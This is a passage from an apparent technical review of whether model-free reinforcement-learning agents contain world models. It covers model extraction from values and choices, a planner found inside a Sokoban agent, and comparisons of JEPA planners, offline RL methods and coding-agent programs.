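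The harder test was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on four goal positions for the fingertip and earned a reward only within 0.2 of the goal. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Part of that accuracy may come from the model's design, because it predicts the change in state and starts out predicting almost no change, which is already a good guess over a short time step.

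Planning is a better test, because a model that just copies the current state is useless for it. Letcher and colleagues trained policies entirely inside the extracted model for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulator. The agent had never been rewarded for a velocity, but its values had to reflect velocity because how soon the fingertip arrives depends on how fast the joints are moving.

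Successor features built from the training rewards could not have solved the last two tasks, because no weighted sum of rewards for fingertip positions gives a reward for a joint angle or a velocity.

The researchers then trained Reacher agents at 42 network sizes, with ten runs each. Across the sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so better agents almost always had more accurate models. Return on the training goals also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the extracted model's usefulness on unseen goals. Since only network size varied, larger networks may have improved both the returns and the models, so these correlations don't show that the agents performed well because of the models.

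In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same world. But the two models shared most of their errors, which may come from the extraction method used for both.

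### Reading a model from choices alone

Many agents have no Q-values to invert, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extract the transitions from an agent's choices, without looking inside its network.

The theorem covers finite worlds in which the agent sees the full state, the dynamics never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and always acts the same way in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state, taking some action, then returning. It can also be a pair of sequences, where completing either one counts as success. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

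The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a certain move from state s succeeds, and the true answer is 80%. The observer asks the agent to go to s, try the move, come back and repeat, ten times in all. The agent may choose between two goals:

- The move succeeds at most r times.
- The move succeeds more than r times.

With r = 7, the first goal is met 32% of the time and the second 68%, so a good agent chooses the second. With r = 8, the first is met 62% of the time, so the agent switches to it. The observer can infer from the switch at 8 that the move's chance of success is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More trials narrow the range, and the observer can repeat this method for every move and every possible next state.

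Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the 80% move, an agent that is perfect at goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.06. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.18, and goals of depth 1,001 lower it to 0.06 again. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

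The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a 1-in-1,000 chance, it allows an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, even for a perfect agent at depth 101. Such an agent may not have learned that a move occasionally drops it into a pit.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain a model of its environment. To reach state B on its next move, it only has to pick the action most likely to get there. It picks the same action whether that action works 60% or 90% of the time, and Richens and colleagues prove that no one can recover the probabilities from its choices.

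They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to worlds they can't fully observe. Its version needs only goals that combine two alternatives.

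Letcher and colleagues calculate that the theorem requires an agent that can handle d × n² × m goals, where d is the depth, n the number of states and m the number of actions. For FourRooms at depth 50, that is about 925,000 goals. Their own method needs at most 68 there because it uses Q-values, which give more information than choices. A choice shows only which of two Q-values is larger.

A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby is often summed up as showing that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to take the same action in every state.

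Both sides can use the new theorem. Richens and colleagues argue that it removes a main reason for avoiding dynamics models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. A defender of value learning could reply that if training on many goals produces the model, nobody has to build it separately. The theorem is about what a trained agent must contain, not how much experience each kind of training takes, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

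### A planner inside a Sokoban agent

The theorems concern information that an outsider could recover. Researchers can look inside an agent's network to ask whether the agent uses that information. Their best case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned a box-pushing game from 250 million transitions without a dynamics model. Its network keeps a grid of internal numbers that lines up with the board, and updates the grid three times before each move. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the numbers at each square which side the agent would next step onto it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. These probes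 did far better than similar ones given only the board.

The probes' answers, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. Changing the agent's internal numbers could make it follow a different plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, that a similar network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. That agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to compute.

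In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers, and 59 of them hold pieces of the plan, such as "a box on this square will go right". The weights connecting these channels shift activity by one square in the direction of the move, so they encode how an action changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Negative values at walls stop a route and travel back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another route can form.

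Erasing the memory of those 59 channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 58 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 points. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the connecting weights 1.4 times stronger, the agent solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kind of weights in four other training runs.

This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce a working planner, but Sokoban makes it easy. The rules are deterministic and the same on every square, and the network applies the same weights to every square, so it only has to learn each rule once. The agent also trained on a huge variety of levels, though with a single reward rule. A memorised route doesn't work on a new level, so this variety probably pushed the network to learn something general, much as a variety of goals would.

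An agent can represent its environment without having a transition model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites work by Wijmans and colleagues, who found map-like representations in navigation agents trained without a dynamics model. A map shows where things are, but an agent needs more than that to predict where an action leads.

### Only as much as the reward requires

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) forced a predictive model to develop by hiding most real observations from the agent. At each step, the agent saw the real observation with a small probability. Otherwise it saw the output of a second network, which received the previous observation and action. The researchers trained both networks on reward alone, with no penalty for wrong predictions.

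Freeman and colleagues trained an agent to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The agent still succeeded when it saw only one frame in ten, and it solved the task about half the time with one in twenty. A second network had learned to fill in the missing frames. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside that network, and some of them could swing up the pole in the original environment. When the agent saw the original environment more often, no useful model emerged, because the agent didn't need one.

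The models were also wrong in ways that didn't matter for the reward. In one, the pole came to rest at a tilt. Balancing a pole that is already upright requires an even less accurate model. Freeman and colleagues point out that a controller designed for randomly chosen dynamics will often balance the real pole, so success at that task is almost no evidence of what the agent has learned.

The Microsoft terminal agents fit this pattern, since training on reward alone barely improved their predictions of terminal output. They may have gained knowledge in a form that this test misses, but if reward had taught them the terminal's dynamics in detail, their predictions should have improved more.

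### Inspecting what an agent expects

Extracting an agent's world model could help people decide whether to trust the agent. Richens and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals rely on an accurate world model to check an agent's plans, and that agents may become capable in places where people have no such model. Their method would get one from the agent itself. It needs only the agent's choices, so an outsider could apply it to a system whose weights are private. The guarantee on the model's accuracy also gets stronger as the agent gets better at long tasks, where the risks are greater.

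The Reacher result points to another use for the model extracted from an agent. An inspector can plan inside it to find tasks that the agent's knowledge would support but that nobody trained it for. Letcher and colleagues suggest such tools for designers who chose the wrong reward and want to reuse what the agent has learned.

Both methods are hard to apply to today's agents. P-learning needs Q-values, which language-model agents trained with GRPO don't have, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a finite set of states. The recovered model also needn't resemble anything the agent computes. An agent that looked up the right action for every situation and goal in a giant table would satisfy the theorem's conditions without planning.

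Nangue Tasse and colleagues inferred transitions from an agent's values for many goals and used them to generate practice data, as Dyna does. They warn that this hurts learning early in training, when the values are still wrong.

The small world gives an example of such an error. Just after the agent discovered G, its stored value for the move from E to F was still −1. By then it knew that F led to a reward of 10, so arriving at F was worth 8. Arriving at E was worth −0.9, the closest match to −1, so matching the numbers gives a model in which trying to move from E to F leaves the agent at E. The agent had never seen this happen, and its replay buffer contained the real move. An inspector who read its out-of-date values as beliefs would attribute to it a belief it never held.

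## Which does better when both are given the same data?

P-learning shows that an agent's values can contain a full model of the transitions, but not which kind of training makes better use of the same recordings. In the most direct test, researchers gave the same recordings to a planner and to five methods that learn a policy. The policy learners did better when good data were plentiful, but not when data were scarce or the task was new, where the planner came out ahead. Later planners have outperformed that one, but they have mostly been compared with other planners. A coding agent that reads an environment's source code has beaten reinforcement learning on many benchmarks, though it starts with far more knowledge.

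### Six methods on the same recordings

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 23 sets of reward-free recordings from two simulated navigation environments. In the main environment, a dot moves around a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms joined by a door. The dot has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room.

Four of the methods are goal-conditioned. GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to a goal, and GCIQL learns Q-values for each goal by TD learning. HIQL uses one value function to train two policies, one that picks subgoals and one that reaches them. CRL is the contrastive method from Park's study. The fifth method, HILP, encodes states so that the distance between two of them reflects the number of steps between them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through the encoded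 space.

The sixth, PLDM, plans with a JEPA model. It encodes the current picture and the goal picture, then predicts the codes that would follow from each of many candidate action sequences. For each sequence, it adds up the distances between the predicted codes and the goal's code. It then uses model-predictive control to choose actions that make this sum small.

The table gives average success rates over three training runs, with three million transitions in each dataset.

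| Method | Good recordings | Recordings that never pass through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

The planner came last when the recordings were good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good recordings because it learns only dynamics. A policy learner can copy a well-chosen route, but a dynamics model learns from it only what each action does, as it would from any other route.

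In the last column, every recording stays inside one room. The goal-conditioned methods take their practice goals from the same recording as the starting state, so they never practise reaching the other room. PLDM did better than all four, although its lead over HIQL was smaller than HIQL's spread between runs. Keeping each recording in one room didn't affect HILP.

The goal-conditioned methods also failed when the recordings were cut to 16 steps, since the hardest trips take about 90. HILP and PLDM could still combine short pieces. They also did best with recordings of random movement, in which the dot mostly stayed near its starting point. PLDM needed the least data, reaching almost 50% success with a few thousand transitions. HILP needed more data than the other policy learners.

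Sobal and colleagues also changed the task after training, so that the first dot had to escape a second dot chasing it. PLDM only needed the sign of its cost reversed, and HILP only needed its direction of travel reversed. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept further away. The goal-conditioned methods couldn't be tested, because they can only be given a place to reach.

The last test measured how well agents could reach goals in mazes with layouts they had never seen. They learned from a million transitions of random actions, spread over 5 to 40 other layouts. PLDM did best, and with five training layouts it was the only method whose success held up as the test mazes became less like the training ones. All six methods solved at least 97% of tasks in a single fixed maze, so the other five could learn a maze but couldn't transfer what they had learned to new layouts.

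### What the planner was given

PLDM's flexibility made it slower to act. It took 13.4 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. That is still about 15 decisions a second, but PLDM's network had only about two million weights, and a larger one would be slower.

Tuning may also have favoured the planner. PLDM's loss is a weighted sum of several terms, and according to a later paper from an overlapping group, the original study tuned the weights extensively for each environment and dataset. The rival methods ran mostly on default settings in the two rooms, although Sobal and colleagues adjusted those methods' learning rates for each maze dataset.

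In the mazes, PLDM's predictor was a small convolutional network. Like the Sokoban agent's network, it applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, which may explain part of PLDM's success on new layouts.

Every method received the goal as a picture, and every task except the chase was to reach a state that a picture can show. The comparison therefore barely covers other kinds of reward. Sobal and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings from simple navigation may not carry over to physical robots.

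### Planning towards a picture

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC applied this kind of planning to real robot arms, according to the V-JEPA 2 paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video without task labels to train a model to predict the effects of actions. They used the model to plan towards a picture of the goal, and arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects. The researchers collected no data from those arms and used no reward.

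This shows that one dynamics model can work for robots and tasks it wasn't trained for, but not whether planning does better than reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would train the reinforcement learning method on the same million hours of video as well as the same 62 hours of robot data.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a much smaller planner from scratch. It has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded in 96% of 50 tasks, averaged over three training runs. PLDM succeeded in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. DINO-WM predicts the codes of a large image network pretrained on about 124 million images, so LeWorldModel did better with much less prior knowledge.

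LeWorldModel also did best on a reaching task. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube, and both competing models did better in a two-room maze, the simplest of the four environments. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

These tasks were short. The goal picture came from 25 steps after the starting state in the same recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. Each plan on Push-T still took up to 45,000 predictions, because the planner tried 300 action sequences of five predicted steps in each of up to 30 rounds of refinement. When Maes and colleagues optimized the actions with gradients through the model instead of sampling them, success fell to 84% with the best of three gradient methods and to 26% with the simplest.

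LeWorldModel also tests two goal-conditioned value learners and an imitation learner, but its discussion ranks its own method only against the other planners. The comparison with PLDM is reasonably fair on tuning, since the paper tries 256 settings of PLDM's loss on Push-T. It then uses the best of those settings in every environment, which may have held PLDM back outside Push-T.

### Longer tasks

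Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, moved the Push-T goal from 25 steps away to 75. LeWorldModel then succeeded 40% of the time, less than half its earlier rate, but the planner's search method and time limit had also changed.

H-JEPA is meant for such distances. It stacks up to four JEPA models, each with its own code, and each level looks twice as far ahead per prediction as the level below. Planning goes from the top down:

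1. The top level searches for a sequence of coarse actions whose last predicted state is close to the goal.
2. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the subgoal for the level below.
3. Each lower level does the same with its own subgoal, until the bottom level chooses real actions.
4. The agent takes ten steps and plans again.

The table gives success rates over 50 tasks and three training runs. The one-level planner is LeWorldModel. The researchers chose each planner's settings on a separate set of tasks, keeping its average under 100 trillion arithmetic operations per episode.

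| Task | Distance to goal | Steps allowed | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | About 82 steps | 350 | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Dot in four rooms | 75 steps | 210 | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Moving a cube | 20 steps | 30 | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 90 | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Results on Push-T got worse because deeper models need longer recordings. Each training sample for the four-level model spans 121 steps, and Push-T episodes average 125, so it had only 14% as many samples as LeWorldModel.

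In the maze, the higher levels discarded the positions of the robot's legs and kept its location. Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested whether a better measure of distance explained the gain. When the bottom level of the three-level model planned alone, with the distance to the goal measured in a higher level's code, it succeeded in at most 22% of tasks. Another rival, HWM, split the task into subgoals but used one code at every level, and its success rate was a little over half of H-JEPA's 73%. The robot apparently needed both the subgoals and the more abstract codes.

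The two levels also did best with different training data. When they were trained one after the other, the best result was 67%, with the bottom level trained on near-random exploration and the top level on purposeful trips. Swapping the datasets gave 2%. This agrees with Sobal and colleagues' finding that a dynamics model can learn from aimless movement, but only for the lower level.

Learning what is predictable can fail on real video. In the DROID recordings of robot arms, the scene changes from episode to episode, and a model trained only on prediction encoded the background and lost the robot. Its plans scored zero. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer each action from the codes before and after it. They then compared the planned path of the robot's hand with a human operator's on 16 clips, without running a robot, and a two-level model scored higher than a one-level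 model. V-JEPA 2-AC and another planner with a frozen encoder scored lower and needed orders of magnitude more computation, though they worked at one frame per second and H-JEPA at five.

H-JEPA's planner still needs a lot of computation for each decision. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) counts 25 to 800 starting sequences per level and 30 to 90 rounds of refinement. It replaces the refinement with a network that proposes plans in one pass, then picks the best of several proposals. This reduces the computation needed for planning by adding something close to a learned policy.

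Another problem with subgoals is that the lower planner often can't reach them, according to *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026). Its method, RS-JEPA, trains the upper level to predict where the lower planner will end up. Like a successor representation, this model depends on the agent's own behaviour. RS-JEPA succeeded on 50.7% of tasks in LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot-arm tasks, and needed about 1/44 as many model evaluations per decision as V-JEPA 2-AC at the same success rate. But it also used about 10,000 practice episodes per group of tasks, so it didn't learn from recordings alone.

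### Reading the source code

All these planners learned their dynamics. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the exact dynamics by letting it read an environment's source code. The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, and it wrote a program that chooses the actions. It could test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes and revise them, and the researchers tested its final choice on new random seeds. The finished program received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents and made no calls to a language model.

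The table gives average scores on 16 tasks in four benchmarks, over three runs. The last two columns compare programs written without and with the source code.

| Benchmark | Model-free learner | Program, no source code | Program, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles (win rate) | QMIX, 43% | 92% | 96% |
| Coordination between agents (return) | MAPPO, −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| MiniGrid navigation (success rate) | DQN, 29% | 100% | 100% |
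| Box2D landing and walking (return) | PPO, 122 | 195 | 212 |

The programs beat the model-free learner on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, where QMIX won 95% of games and the program 85%. DreamerV3 beat the programs at both walking tasks.

The programs usually needed far less experience. The next table shows how many environment steps each method took to reach a set target on some of the tasks.

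| Task | Model-free learner | Learner with a dynamics model | Program, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Three agents spreading out to cover targets | 2,900,000 | 166,667 | 2,500 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Moon landing without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walking | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

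The targets for the coordination and Box2D tasks were easy because the researchers used the worst final score among the three model-free runs. On the harder walking course, that target was −99. The program reached it after 59,193 steps but finished with an average of only −13.

Access to the source code improved scores on eight tasks, lowered them on three and made no difference on five. Programs written without it still beat the model-free learners on almost every task. Most of the advantage over the reinforcement learning agents, which started with no prior knowledge, therefore came from what the language model already knew and its skill at writing and revising programs. The benchmarks are public and popular, so the language model may also have seen their code during training.

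Access to the code mattered more when the agent had only recordings. In a simulated kitchen where successful demonstrations were scarce, the agent's programs completed all four jobs in 92% of episodes when it had the source code and 3% when it didn't. The recorded rewards didn't identify which object had reached its target, but the code contained the rules for judging each job complete, so the agent could sort the recordings by object. The code therefore gave the agent information about the reward as much as about the dynamics.

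Given only recordings, the programs also led on average in mazes, but they fell behind in precise control. On simulated walking robots, the best reinforcement learning method averaged 81 and the programs averaged 60. On a robot hand, plain imitation scored 35 and the programs scored 17. The gap was widest when the walking data came from an agent that was still learning. With that data, the program scored 17 on one robot and the best rival scored 82. Knowing exactly how joints and contacts work doesn't tell the agent which movements will keep a robot upright.

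Some programs did badly when conditions changed. The program for eight units against nine couldn't run with other team sizes, because the observations had a different format. After one revision without further practice, it won 94% of battles with ten units against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. When the researchers shortened the units' sight in the original battle, the program won 4% and QMIX won 95%. A navigation program that avoided moving obstacles perfectly on its original grid succeeded 15% of the time on a smaller, randomised one, though one revision raised that to 100%.

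The comparison counts environment steps but not the cost of running Codex, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge should also count. Weak baselines may have widened the gap. DQN scored zero on the key-and-door task, where the agent sees only a small area around itself, while DreamerV3, which has a memory, solved it. The method also needs an environment whose code is available, so it suits simulators and software better than a kitchen or a street.

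### Conditions and winners

Three studies from earlier cover very large datasets and fixed rewards. The table sets them beside the comparisons above.

| Study | Reward | Data | Task | Dynamics | Method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues | New goal each time | Plentiful and good | Up to about 90 steps | Learned | HILP, with the planner last |
| Sobal and colleagues | New goal each time | A few thousand transitions | Up to about 90 steps | Learned | Planner |
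| Sobal and colleagues | Reversed after training | Plentiful and good | 100 steps | Learned | Planner |
| Maes and colleagues | New goal each time | 10,000 to 20,000 episodes | 25 steps | Learned | LeWorldModel on two tasks, older planners on two |
| Zhang, Terver and colleagues | New goal each time | 1 to 10 million transitions | 20 to 82 steps | Learned | Planner with two or three levels |
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | Fixed | Up to 1,600 practice episodes | Games, navigation, landing | Known | Written program |
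| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | Fixed | Recordings only | Walking robots, robot hand | Known | Offline reinforcement learning or imitation |
| Park and colleagues, scaling study | New goal each time | Up to a billion transitions | 1,000 steps or more | Not modelled | Value learning with long targets or subgoals, except on the cubes |
| Fujimoto and colleagues, MR.Q | Fixed | New experience during training | Control tasks, Atari | Learned | MR.Q on control, DreamerV3 on Atari |
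| Van Hasselt and colleagues | Fixed | Two hours of play | Atari | Replayed from a buffer | Q-learning with more replay |
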